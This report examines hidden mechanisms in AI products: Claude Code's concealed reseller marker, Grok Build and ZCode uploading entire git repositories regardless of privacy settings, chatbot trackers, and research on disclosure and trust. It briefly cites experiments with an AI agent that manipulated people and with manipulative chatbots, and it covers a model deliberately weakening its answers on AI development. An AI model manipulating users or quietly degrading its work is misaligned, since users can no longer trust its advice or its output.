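Anthropic has presented distillation as a threat to national security, but it also has a large commercial interest in stopping it. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheap models that match its own within months would make those shares worth less. Belanger reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had urged the US government to treat distillation attacks as intellectual property theft, and that Anthropic wanted penalties such as blocking access to advanced models, chips and American data centres. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026). High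 figures for fraudulent exchanges strengthen the case for new rules.

That interest is a reason to check Anthropic's figures, which outsiders have not been able to do, but the complaint could still be true. Some of the support for it comes from researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who found substantial evidence of distillation in most of the Chinese models they tested, according to a Washington Post report that Belanger summarises. One of Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes identified itself as Claude. A model could also learn to do that from Claude's answers on public websites, so this is weaker evidence of fraudulent accounts than of copying in general.

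The warning was useful to Chinese companies. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) reports that analysts expected it to speed up a move already under way to Chinese coding tools, including ByteDance's Trae, Alibaba's Qoder, Tencent's CodeBuddy and Zhipu's ZCode. The warning also let Beijing accuse Anthropic of spying two weeks after Anthropic had accused Alibaba of copying its technology. Antiy's paper joins this dispute after a fairly restrained technical section, arguing that Anthropic trained its models on the knowledge of the whole world and therefore has an ethical duty not to exclude users by country.

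The advice in the database's warning fits less well with a campaign to drive out foreign software. Under that advice, people could keep using Claude Code if they upgraded, even though, as Tom's Hardware observed, the program had not gone through the review that China requires of AI models. A government that only wanted developers to switch could have told them to uninstall it. The warning seems more like a normal security notice that was given an exaggerated label and issued at a convenient time.

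The developers who first described the marker did not rely on either government. They published the code, and anyone with the same version could check it. Politics may well have determined how strongly companies and officials reacted, but it does not affect whether Anthropic should have told its users.

### A more open way to do the same thing

Thereallo called the marker "not a malicious feature" and accepted that Anthropic had good reason to look for resellers and distillation, but objected to the method because hiding a signal in punctuation makes "every other privacy claim harder to believe". Thereallo suggested that Anthropic could have the client send the result in a documented telemetry field, make its policy on custom gateways visible, and announce the check in the release notes. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* adds that Anthropic could block the gateways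 it does not support.

Resellers handle the whole request before Anthropic sees it, and a dishonest one would have every reason to tamper with a documented field meant to expose it. Resellers had to discover the punctuation markers before they could tamper with them. The hidden markers may therefore have given Anthropic about three months of more reliable information than a documented field would have.

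This argument supports keeping some details secret, but not saying nothing. Anthropic could have stated that Claude Code checks the time zone and any custom address to detect unauthorised resale, and that it may include the result in requests. It would not have needed to publish the lists or describe the exact encoding. Honest users would have learned what information was leaving their computers, and resellers would have learned little, since Anthropic had announced in February that it was using "behavioral fingerprinting" to find distillation.

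In Thereallo's version, a company with a legitimate internal gateway could have read the field, seen that Anthropic had classified it as a suspected reseller, and asked for a correction. With the marker, the company would probably have noticed a problem only if Anthropic closed its account, and even then it would not have known that its gateway's address might be the reason.

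## Grok Build and ZCode: coding agents that uploaded whole projects

The hidden marker in Claude Code carried three bits of information. In July and September 2026, independent researchers found that two other coding agents sent entire software projects to their vendors. These were Grok Build, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and ZCode, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad. Both had visible settings that seemed to limit what the vendor could do with a user's code, but none stopped the upload.

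### Why a project's history can contain deleted passwords

Most developers track their changes with Git, a program that records the state of a project's files in a hidden folder named .git each time they save a version. Suppose a developer saves a version containing a database password on Monday and removes the password on Tuesday. Git still has Monday's version, so anyone with a copy of the folder can recover the password with one command. The old password becomes harmless only when the developer also changes it on the database.

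In *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded*, Stan (2026) lists other things that stay in the history, such as abandoned branches, the names of internal servers, and messages that nobody expected an outsider to read. A vendor that copies the .git folder can therefore obtain material the developer believes is gone.

### What Grok Build sent to xAI

The Grok Build findings come from *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026). The researcher passed the agent's traffic through a proxy that decrypted and recorded each request. The test projects contained fake passwords and unique strings of text so that cereblab could trace captured text to a particular file.

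When the agent read a settings file with a fake API key and a fake database password, the client sent both to xAI unredacted, once in the request to the model and again in a session archive that xAI stored. As cereblab concedes, any agent that relies on a remote model has to send it the files it works on. But a vendor could mask passwords first, and it does not have to store what it receives. The fake credentials did not have the format of real keys, so the test can't rule out a filter that recognises that format.

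The second finding was that Grok Build uploaded the whole project even when cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and not to open any files. It sent the project as a Git bundle, a single file that contains a project and its history. From the captured bundle, cereblab rebuilt all four saved versions of the project and all 47 files, including one planted for the agent to leave alone. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

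The model may well have obeyed the instruction. In a similar run, the contents of an unread file never appeared in the requests to the model. A different part of the client uploaded the project, and telling the model not to read a file had no effect on that upload.

To see how the upload scaled, cereblab ran the agent on a project with 12 GB of random data. When cereblab stopped recording, the client had sent 5.1 GiB to storage and 192 KB to the model, a ratio of about 27,800 to one. That ratio depends on the size of the test project and on when the recording ended. It would have been about 61,000 to one if the upload had finished, and the bundle from the 47-file project was only 152 KB. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* describes the ratio as how much more data the client uploaded than the task required, which makes it sound like a typical figure.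 The large test does establish that the volume uploaded did not depend on what the agent read. The client kept uploading even after the account had reached its usage limit and the model had begun refusing requests, so the data can't have been needed only for the model's answers.

Other users reported signs of the same behaviour. In a comment under cereblab's analysis, a developer called wetlink described a log with 339 queued uploads from four projects. In one session, the project was the user's entire home folder. Willison (2026) quotes another person who started the agent in a home folder and saw it upload private keys, a password manager's database, and family photos and videos.

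The Next Web reports that xAI had marketed Grok Build as not transmitting code. The installation script and quickstart guide did not mention the upload, though cereblab had not searched all of xAI's documentation.

### How xAI responded

Within about two days of the analysis, xAI switched the upload off from its servers. Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), developers might still have to replace any passwords and keys in their projects, since deletion can't undo earlier access. On 15 July the company published Grok Build's code under an open licence. Willison had seen no official explanation of why the agent had uploaded the projects.

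The server switch quickly protected people who had not updated the program, but it left the ability to upload in their copies, and xAI could have turned it on again. The published code lets outsiders check later versions. Amplifying's *grok build* describes the code's history as a single bulk entry, however, so readers can't trace when xAI added the upload or how it changed. The same guide lists the stored data as deleted, but users can't confirm that by inspecting the client.

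### The 313 MB file on a full laptop

Zhipu launched ZCode in July 2026. *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪*, by 林 and 郑 of the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Zhipu promoted it as a way to escape remote control by the vendor. *智谱ZCode“偷传代码”风波* (古月, 2026) cites a broker's estimate that ZCode had more than a million users by mid-August and twice as many a month later.

In *Inside ZCode* (2026), a paying customer who writes as ferstar describes finding a 313 MB encrypted file in ZCode's data folder on 18 September while trying to free up space on a laptop. A small status file beside it recorded that ZCode had packed 345 MB from a commercial project and had tried 564 times to upload the result. Every attempt failed, so this archive never left the laptop.

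ferstar unpacked the client's code to find out where the data was going. The client first requested permission to upload from Zhipu's server. The server returned temporary credentials for a storage service run by Alibaba, a size limit and a public encryption key. The client then compressed the project, encrypted it with a new random key, and encrypted that key with the public one. It sent the archive directly to Alibaba's storage, which notified Zhipu.

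Data encrypted with a public key can be decrypted only with the matching private key. Zhipu kept that private key on its servers, so neither ferstar nor the ZCode program could open the file on ferstar's own disk. He argued that such a key had only one use, which was to let Zhipu read the code whenever it wanted. He was right that the arrangement makes no sense for restoring files locally, since the user's machine would need the private key. But a service that writes documentation in the cloud also has to read the code, so the key alone doesn't prove bad intent. The encryption prevented other parties from reading the code, but it didn't protect users from Zhipu or let them check the contents before upload.

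However, ZCode had saved an unencrypted list of what it packed. One such list contained 42,411 files, and the .git folder accounted for 86.6% of their total size. According to DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026), 56.8% of the total was Git's cache of large files, 29.6% was its store of saved versions, and 0.2% was a log of local operations. It is therefore slightly misleading to call the whole folder project history, as news reports often did. Source code and documents outside .git made up the remaining 13.4% of the total.

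To avoid uploading sensitive files, ZCode's filters excluded common types of key file and anything over 1 MB. But 林 and 郑 explain that the program checked its rules in order, and the rule that admitted the .git folder came first. ZCode would therefore have skipped a key file in the working folder but uploaded an old copy of it from the Git history.

The ZCode client packed the project before each question to the model and again when a task ended, up to 62 times in one active session. When ferstar deleted the waiting archive, ZCode built a new one within half an hour.

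Using a small public project of 538 files, which compressed to about 15 KB, ferstar confirmed one upload to Zhipu. Another developer, Feng Ruohang, repeated the investigation on a different computer and found at least one snapshot that the server had marked as accepted. Feng also found that the client requested upload credentials with every question and packed the project only if the server granted them. Zhipu could therefore start or stop the collection remotely, and the code on a user's machine doesn't reveal how many projects Zhipu collected.

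### Settings that acted after the upload

The ZCode component that packed and uploaded projects started with the program and needed only a logged-in user. It did not check either of the two settings visible to users that appeared relevant. One, "optimise experience", controlled whether Zhipu could use data for training. The other, "repository snapshot index", controlled whether Zhipu's server built a searchable index of a snapshot after it arrived.

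A setting affects only the parts of a program that check it. ZCode packed and uploaded a project before indexing it and possibly training on it. Turning off both settings could prevent the indexing and training, but not the packing and uploading. Users could easily have thought that the "repository snapshot index" setting controlled the snapshots themselves. The labels may have been accurate, but they falsely reassured cautious users. That is arguably worse than having no setting, because people who think they have dealt with a problem stop looking for it.

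Grok Build had the same fault. cereblab captured an upload of the whole project even with "Improve the model" turned off, and xAI's server still signaled to the client that uploads were enabled. After the complaints, xAI added a privacy command. Another capture showed that the command controlled how long xAI kept data, not what the client sent.

xAI responded that when users had disabled data upload, "this choice was respected", according to the statement that Willison quotes. That could be true of a different setting. wetlink found that a line in Grok Build's configuration file did block the whole-project upload, even when other settings tried to force it. But few people who had already turned off "Improve the model" would have searched a configuration file for a second switch. Even wetlink got the details wrong at first, reporting that two other entries in the file did nothing and then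 discovering that settings elsewhere on the computer had overridden them during the test. The reliable check was to change a setting and watch the traffic.

### Zhipu's explanation

Zhipu apologised to users in its official chat group on the day ferstar published. 凤凰网's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026) summarises the statement. Zhipu attributed the problem to "code repository indexing", a feature meant to help users build an index on their own machines, return to earlier points in a session, and generate a "Repo Wiki", a set of pages that document a project. It said that generating a wiki page could trigger an upload and that the feature was on by default at launch. It also said that it destroyed the data as soon as it had made the page, and that it had already fixed the problem. Zhipu promised to publish ZCode's code and invite an outside review, and gave every user an extra reset of the weekly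 usage allowance.

The explanation leaves out much of what ferstar found. ZCode packed the project whenever a user asked a question, whether or not they wanted a wiki. An index on the user's own machine doesn't require an upload. The wiki doesn't need the project's history either, since Zhipu's current documentation states that the feature does not read the .git folder and sends only filtered code. Zhipu did not say why the earlier archives had consisted mostly of that folder. Its privacy policy covered files that users submitted "through conversation", which is a poor description of a whole project copied in the background.

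Users then found a ZCode changelog entry from 16 September, two days before ferstar's post, in which Zhipu reported that version 3.12.2 used less memory when uploading repository snapshots. 林 and 郑 reason that engineers would not optimise the memory use of an accidental upload, so it must have been a normal feature under active development. That seems right, although the entry is not evidence that anyone planned to deceive users, since a company would not normally put a secret in its changelog. Zhipu deleted the entry after the controversy began, which is harder to excuse because it removed a public record of the feature just when customers were trying to find out what had happened.

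Some critics suspected that Zhipu wanted training data. 林 and 郑 explain why the archives would be valuable. A project's history shows how programmers changed code and often why. Snapshots taken before and after each task, combined with a record of which changes the user undid, show whether the agent's work was any good. Private projects also make good tests because no model has been trained on them. But a company that wanted this material would have had little reason to pay to store hundreds of megabytes of cached large files. The two journalists think it more likely that engineers reused a general packing routine and managers released the product too fast. The crude selection of files supports this explanation. Zhipu denies that it ever trained on the code.

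Taiyuan Chengming Technology, a maker of office software, doubted that Zhipu had fixed the problem because it said it had detected uploads in the early hours of 18 September. This is weak evidence, because those uploads came before Zhipu apologised that afternoon and released the corrected client, version 3.14.0, on 19 September. Zhipu could have stopped the uploads before the release by refusing to issue credentials from its server, but no outsider could tell whether it had.

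### What the published code and the audits covered

Both promises had some result within three days. On 21 September Zhipu published ZCode's source code, and ferstar confirmed that the upload function was gone. Stan (2026) reports in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* that the published project contained only two saved versions. The full history, which Zhipu withheld, would have shown when ZCode began uploading customers' project histories and why. Zhipu also kept a closed version of ZCode, and according to 古月, users of the open version did not get the closed version's discounts and free usage. Users who stay with the closed version cannot learn exactly what they are running by reading the open code.

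For the outside review, Zhipu hired the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, and the security company NSFOCUS. *智谱 ZCode 官宣开源* (杨, 2026) reprints their findings as Zhipu presented them. The academy found no data in the storage area that ZCode had used, and NSFOCUS confirmed that Zhipu had deleted the data and the storage area. Both reviewers found that version 3.14.0 could no longer create or upload the snapshots.

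These results are useful to anyone deciding whether to keep using ZCode. They are less useful to a company whose code Zhipu already received, because no one can tell from an empty storage area what it once held, who opened it or whether anyone made copies. Deleting the contents may have made those questions harder to answer. Zhipu promised to publish a full assessment report.

Chengming's letter, described in 虎嗅's *比Grok Build、Cursor 都狠？* (2026), gave Zhipu until 10 October to explain where the data had gone, including whether any had left China. Another business customer said ZCode had packed and uploaded code and server credentials from nine private projects. Zhipu called the companies' accusations untrue, according to 财新网's *智谱被指未经用户允许上传数据 随后致歉并开源ZCode* (2026).

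虎嗅's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026) reported on 26 September that nearly 400 developers had joined groups seeking redress. Some wanted refunds, while others wanted to know whether their code had left their machines. 古月 reports that the founder of a company with a dozen or so employees banned ZCode a month after making Zhipu's model the company's main one. Investors were calmer, and Zhipu's shares closed 1.79% higher on 21 September after falling more than 5% that morning.

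### A service for users needs less secrecy

Zhipu presented its upload as part of a service to users, whereas Anthropic had hidden its marker in Claude Code to protect itself. Zhipu therefore had less reason to keep quiet, although its helpful purpose sounds easier to forgive. Anthropic could argue that resellers would tamper with a marker they knew about, but a wiki works just as well when the user knows how Zhipu makes it. Zhipu could have asked before generating the first page, and anyone who refused would have lost only the wiki. An anti-abuse feature is harder to make optional because the people it targets would turn it off.

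When a vendor states the benefit of collecting data, outsiders can also check whether it collected more than that benefit requires. Pages that explain a project need its current code, which made up less than a seventh of the data on ferstar's list. The rest suggests carelessness or a second purpose. Anthropic's marker fits its purpose more closely, because its three bits about a user's time zone and connection are not much more than a search for resellers would need. xAI gave no purpose for its upload, so outsiders can't make the same comparison.

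### Advertising trackers in chatbots

Undisclosed or poorly disclosed data flows also occur outside coding agents. Many websites include trackers, small pieces of code from companies such as Meta and Google that report visits for advertising and measurement. On a news site, a tracker may reveal which article someone read. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) explains that chatbots are more sensitive because their pages can contain prompts, titles generated from those prompts, conversation identifiers and account details, sometimes in the web address.

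In *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), the Spanish research institute IMDEA Networks reports finding trackers from outside companies in all four assistants it examined: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. The institute names Meta, Google and TikTok among the recipients and warns that the trackers could expose data about users' conversations and activity.

The four-out-of-four count shows how many products contained trackers, not how many leaked conversations. ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, argues that the institute framed its results too dramatically, and points out that it admitted having no evidence that trackers read any conversations. In ndurner's reading, a tracker could have accessed the text in only two of the products, Grok and some configurations of Perplexity, where it received a permanent link to the conversation. That is still a serious flaw if anyone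 who has the link can open it.

PPC Land's *your ai chatbot may be sharing your prompts with ad networks* describes a broader test of 20 chatbots. The researchers opened a new account with each, submitted a prompt and recorded all browser traffic until the answer arrived. They decoded the traffic and searched it for the prompt and for details that identified the user, including encoded versions that a simple text search would miss. They then worked out which company had received each match. If a chatbot offered a private or temporary mode, they repeated the test with it switched on. Like cereblab's captures with "Improve the model" turned off, these repeat tests checked what data was sent with a privacy setting in use.

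## What the cases show about trust, regulators and customers leaving

The table compares eleven cases, from music CDs to coding agents. In the official action column, "none known" means no action was known as of early December 2026.

| Case | Hidden mechanism | Stated purpose | Time hidden | Finder | First reply | Official action | Evidence of defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony BMG, 2005 | Rootkit and copy blocker on CDs | Limit copying | Over 6 months | Guarino and Russinovich, separately | Dismissed the concern | FTC order, settlements with over 40 states | One album's online ranking fell, partly because of the recall |
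| Volkswagen, 2015 | Full pollution controls only during tests | None | Years (design began in 2006) | Researchers, then regulators | Blamed technical faults | Guilty plea, about $20 billion in all | US sales fell, mostly for lack of diesels |
| Uber, 2017 | False app for officials | Stop fraud, protect drivers | Over 2 years in Portland | *New York Times* | Promised to stop using it on regulators | US criminal investigation, London licence refused and later granted | None measured |
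| Apple, 2017 | Slowing of iPhones with worn batteries | Prevent shutdowns | 11 months | TeckFire and Poole | Confirmed it | Penalties in Italy, France and the US | None measured |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Switch to another model in sensitive conversations | Protect distressed users | Unclear | Users | Explained it the next day | None known | Complaints |
| Codex, 2026 | Switch to a weaker model after suspicious requests | Prevent cyberattacks | About a week | A subscriber reading logs | Planned notices | None known | Complaints |
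| Claude Code quality, 2026 | Lost reasoning, shorter messages | Save time and cost, cut wordiness | 4 to 15 days each | Users, then Anthropic | Implied users were largely to blame | None known | Use kept growing |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Weaker answers on AI development | Slow risky development | Up to 2 days (policy published at launch) | Readers of the system card | Apologised and made limits visible | None known | Researchers' stated distrust |
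| Claude Code marker, 2026 | Signals in the punctuation of a date | Detect resale and distillation | About 3 months | LegitMichel777 and Thereallo | Called it an experiment, promised removal | Chinese security warning | Alibaba's ban, with mixed motives |
| Grok Build, 2026 | Upload of whole projects | None | Unclear | cereblab | Switched it off, promised deletion | None known | Maker gained business customers |
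| ZCode, 2026 | Upload of whole projects | Index code, write documentation | Over 2 months | ferstar | Apologised the same day | None known | One small company's ban, demands for refunds |

### Disclosure can lower trust too

Disclosing something unwelcome can reduce trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, found that people consistently trusted others less for disclosing that they had used generative AI in their work. The 13 experiments involved more than 5,000 participants, according to University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Readers also believe news less when it is labelled as written by AI, according to UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*. But people who hide their use of AI lose even more trust if someone else exposes them, the researchers write in University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust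 you less*.

A company that cared only about its reputation could weigh these outcomes against each other. Let a be the trust it loses by disclosing a mechanism, b the larger amount it loses if an outsider exposes it, and p the chance of exposure. Disclosure is the better choice only if

p × b > a

If exposure reduced trust three times as much as disclosure, the company would do better to hide anything with less than a one-in-three chance of discovery. Nobody has measured a or b for hidden mechanisms, and an employee who admits to using a chatbot is a poor proxy for a vendor that admits to weakening one. Still, the inequality helps explain why secrecy is most tempting on a vendor's own servers, where the chance of discovery, p, is small.

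Sometimes a vendor deserves to lose trust. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI agent that manipulated people. One group saw disclosures of its tactics, and a control group did not. The disclosures made people less likely to change their beliefs in response to the agent and lowered the average rating of its good intentions to 3.51, compared with 5.02 in the control group. At the end, the researchers told both groups about the agent's real incentive, but the control group still rated its advice more highly. Explaining the incentive afterward therefore did not fully make up for the missing disclosures.

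Trust in AI in general fell in both groups, so one manipulative product may reduce trust in other vendors too. The Volkswagen scandal seems to have hurt other German carmakers in the same way.

Surveys provide less evidence about the real AI cases. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026, the month of the dispute over Fable 5. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. Most Claude users evidently still trusted it, since 76% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it. But Zou has no earlier survey to compare this with, and most users had probably never heard of a safeguard against building frontier models.

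Zou found that more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether their assistant's vendor trained on those conversations. After adjusting for other differences between users, Zou found that people who did know used an average of 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats or deleting their history. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. These results suggest that a clear notice would change behaviour more than further alarming news coverage would, but they are correlations, and cautious people may be more likely to look up a policy.

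### What an apology can repair

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues ran two studies of how people respond to an apology or a denial after an accusation. An apology restored more trust when the accusation was about competence, and a denial restored more when it was about integrity. In their explanation, observers can dismiss one failure as an exception because capable people sometimes do bad work, but they give one dishonest act more weight because they assume honest people never cheat.

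This may be why vendors like to describe a hidden mechanism as a mistake or an experiment. It also fits Halderman and Felten's remark that Sony BMG's customers were less forgiving of deliberate risks than they might have been of a bug. Hidden mechanisms are deliberate by definition, so they usually raise doubts about integrity. Based on the first result alone, a vendor should deny everything. But Kim and colleagues also found that an apology worked better if evidence of guilt emerged later. Such evidence often emerges in software, because anyone with the same version of Claude Code could check Thereallo's findings.

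That second result may not hold for companies, since Fuoli et al. found that a company restored more trust by denying an accusation than by apologising, even when the evidence against it was strong. In two laboratory studies, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007, *Silence Speaks Volumes*) found that declining to comment was a poor response to either kind of accusation, because it neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement. All these experiments measure what helps the accused, and a false denial that restores trust leaves customers worse informed than before.

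The best evidence from real customers comes from Uber. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment with 1.5 million riders whose cars had arrived late. Apologies worked best with a coupon for a future trip, and some apologies did worse than no message. The researchers argue in VoxEU's *Why do we apologise?* that apologies work because they have a downside for the company. One downside is that customers expect better behaviour afterwards, so the worst outcome for a company is to apologise and then disappoint them again.

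Apple's cheap batteries and the extra usage that Anthropic and Zhipu gave their users resemble the coupon. Anthropic also came close to the worst outcome, because users discovered the Claude Code marker less than three weeks after it apologized for Fable 5's invisible limits. No one has measured how much the second discovery hurt the company. The coupon was for a late car, which is a failure of competence, so similar compensation may do less for customers who think a vendor deceived them.

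### Anger, intentions and cancellations

Almost every case drew angry posts, but these do not show that anyone left. Stated intentions are not much better evidence. Safety researchers said they were reluctant to use Fable 5, and nearly 400 ZCode users joined groups seeking redress, but we cannot tell from this how many people stopped using either product.

JetBrains, which sells its own programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 developers between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 39% used Claude Code at work, up from 18% in January. OpenAI's Codex rose from 3% to 16% over the same period. The survey began after Claude Code's month of poor quality in the spring, so the decline in quality did not stop the product from growing. The survey is weaker evidence about the hidden marker, because many developers probably answered before anyone had exposed it. GitHub Copilot,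 which is not among the eleven cases, fell from 29% to 21% in a year, so a coding tool can lose many users without a scandal like these.

Companies' payments show the same pattern. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) uses spending by American businesses that manage expenses through Ramp. In June, the month of the Fable 5 dispute, the share paying Anthropic rose 1.4 percentage points to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share fell 0.1 points to 39.5%. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) puts the October shares at 44.8% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI. The share paying SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok Build, rose 2.2 points that month to 6.3%, three months after cereblab exposed its uploads.

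Earlier figures in the series are hard to compare with these. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) puts Anthropic's April share at 34.4%, but Ramp's June figures imply 41% in May. Ramp may have revised its data, since a rise of more than six points in one month would be extraordinary.

Ramp counts a company as a customer if it pays anything, so a firm that moved most of its work elsewhere would still count. Spending could reveal such a shift, but other changes at the time could also have affected spending. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* calls the adoption of Fable 5 "mediocre" and reports that some companies made cheaper models the default to save money. In the same months, the US government suspended Fable 5, and Anthropic and OpenAI cut prices. In May, before Anthropic released Fable 5, VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*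 (2026) had already named high costs and a shortage of computing power as threats to Anthropic's lead.

Nathan Lambert predicted in Interconnects that the Fable 5 affair would rally developers of open models. That may have happened, but business adoption of these models barely sped up. As a rough measure of the use of open and Chinese models, Ramp tracks the share of AI-buying businesses that use platforms serving many different models. That share rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August, or about 0.26 points a month before the affair and 0.3 points a month after it. In June, 93.2% of the businesses on these platforms also used Anthropic. JetBrains found that 7% of developers used the open-source agent OpenCode, but it gives no earlier figure for comparison.

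Individual subscribers come and go so often that a small protest would be hard to detect. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study in which Mark Egan and three colleagues used American card payments to estimate that the four big AI providers each keep between 20% and 45% of paying customers for a year. If customers left at a steady rate, a provider would lose between 6% and 13% of them in an ordinary month. An extra 1% leaving in the month of a scandal would barely be noticeable, especially since switching also rises when companies release new models. The data end in April 2026, so they don't cover subscribers' reactions to Fable 5, the Claude Code marker or the project uploads.

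Bans by organisations are easier to interpret than sales, because someone made a decision and usually gave a reason, but there are few of them. Alibaba's ban is harder to interpret than most, because the company had a competing product and was not supposed to be using Claude at all. eWeek also points out that Alibaba's decision did not confirm China's technical claims. The ZCode ban is a clearer example, but it came from the founder of a company of about a dozen people.

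### Why distrustful customers stay

Suppose a customer values a product at A and its closest rival at B, and that changing over costs k. If distrust lowers the value of the first product by d, the customer leaves only if

d > (A − B) + k

For example, a developer may think that one coding agent saves them $60 more worth of work a month than the next best, and that switching would cost the equivalent of $20 a month over the first year. The developer would then leave only if getting away from a vendor they distrust was worth more than $80 a month to them. A developer who would lose less by switching might leave over a much smaller grievance.

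For most consumers, d may be small. In an experiment with hypothetical subscriptions, Zou estimated that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from seeing their conversations and $2.97 to keep those conversations out of training. A company with secret source code would presumably pay far more. Many Volkswagen owners may have had little personal reason to leave, since the excess exhaust mostly harmed other people.

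The gap between A and B was probably large for Claude Code. In January, before either of its cases in the table, JetBrains (2026) measured 91% satisfaction among its users and the highest loyalty scores on the market. Developers who disliked the marker would have had to give up a tool they liked very much.

The switching cost k includes whatever customers would have to rebuild elsewhere, such as the conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files that Zou mentions. A development team may also have written instructions and scripts for one particular agent. By contrast, a listener who distrusted Sony BMG could stop buying its CDs.

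Customers who use several products can leave one more easily. In Zou's survey, 43% of users relied on different assistants for different tasks. Kharazian found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share a year earlier. These customers can stop giving a vendor sensitive work without cancelling anything, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they trust it. The card study suggests that people also became more willing to substitute one AI service for another as the products improved. If that continues, the next vendor to hide something could lose more customers than the vendors in these cases did.

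Some people stay because they do not expect better elsewhere. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, found scepticism, resignation and ambivalence about how the companies handle private information. Many recognised the risks but kept sharing it because they valued what they got. Continued use is therefore poor evidence that customers approve of a vendor's conduct.

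### What came before a penalty

All the fines and large settlements came from the older cases. Volkswagen, Apple and Sony BMG each caused harm that investigators could measure or demonstrate, namely exhaust gases, slower phones and computers open to attack. The harm in the AI cases is harder to establish. Nobody has shown that the Claude Code marker harmed any legitimate user, and a company whose code went to xAI or Zhipu may never learn whether anyone read it.

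False statements helped the authorities' cases but were not essential. Sony BMG's licence denied that the software collected information, and Volkswagen concealed its software from the officials who approved its cars. Apple's February 2017 description of its update was true but incomplete, and French prosecutors penalised the company for what it left out.

Apple's case also shows that a vendor can pay heavily without a long denial, since Apple confirmed the slowing within days of Poole's analysis. But a cover-up can lead to further charges. Volkswagen's three felonies included obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements.

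Officials may be readier to act against foreign companies. The United States punished Volkswagen, Italy and France punished Apple, and China issued the only official warning about the Claude Code marker. But Apple paid at least $423 million in the United States, compared with €35 million in fines in Italy and France, so its being foreign there does not explain most of what it paid. London also treated Uber, an American company, more harshly than Portland did, but regulators in the two cities were considering different questions.

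Volkswagen needed official approval for its new models, and Uber needed a licence in London. An authority that can withhold approval or a licence can make the vendor explain itself. Officials without that power have to prove what a program did, often with evidence that only the vendor holds.

Four older cases are too few to separate these influences, especially since several occurred together in the Volkswagen case. Comparing one company's conduct at different times is more informative, because much else stays the same. For example, the American states penalised Apple for slowing phones in secret but let it keep slowing them openly.

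It is also too early to conclude that authorities will tolerate hidden mechanisms in AI products. Italy fined Apple ten months after the company's admission, and the settlement with the American states took almost three years. Apple had paid no fines when its case was as old as the Fable 5 and Grok Build cases are now. Authorities can act sooner, as Texas did when it sued Sony BMG within a month, but a lack of early action is weak evidence that they won't act later.

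### The mechanisms nobody hears about

The eleven cases became known because someone found or published each mechanism and enough people objected. That makes them a biased sample of what vendors hide. Suppose vendors ship 100 hidden mechanisms and 20 of them do noticeable harm. If outsiders discover half of those 20 but only 5% of the other 80, they will know of 10 harmful mechanisms and 4 others. Harmful mechanisms would make up 71% of the known cases but 20% of the total.

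The bias can also run the other way, because the most harmful mechanisms may be the best hidden. Outsiders found the marker and the two project uploads on users' own machines, OpenAI's servers reported its model switches, and Anthropic published the limits on Fable 5. None of the seven AI cases involves a vendor that deliberately weakened answers on its own servers, said nothing and left no trace. We can't tell from the table whether vendors don't do this or outsiders haven't caught them.

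Users may not report a problem even when they see one. Some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, noticed something strange but assumed "that's probably just how the LLM works". Others, especially those who knew little about AI, doubted their own judgement. Relying on users like these to report silent degradation would be a poor way to detect it early.

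People also tolerate many hidden mechanisms that they know about in general terms. Email providers do not explain to every sender why a message went to the spam folder, and banks keep the exact rules of their fraud checks secret. Few customers regard this as a scandal, because they know the filters exist, usually benefit from them, and can often fix a mistake by checking the spam folder or calling the bank. These filters are not in the table because they cause so little outrage, so the table exaggerates how often secrecy about detection methods leads to trouble.

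Choosing the products first and then looking for hidden mechanisms would give a fairer estimate. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues came close to this by monitoring a large set of AI endpoints, and the tracker study of 20 chatbots also began with a list of products. Checking coding agents in a similar way at each release could show how common undisclosed uploads and markers are, including in products that nobody has complained about.

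## What existing law requires vendors to disclose

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law specifically about hidden mechanisms. Vendors' duties come from general rules against misleading customers, from privacy law, and from newer rules for online platforms and AI models. These rules apply fairly clearly to undisclosed uploads. They are harder to apply to a concealed signal, and harder still to an answer that a vendor secretly weakens.

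### Deception and unfairness in the United States

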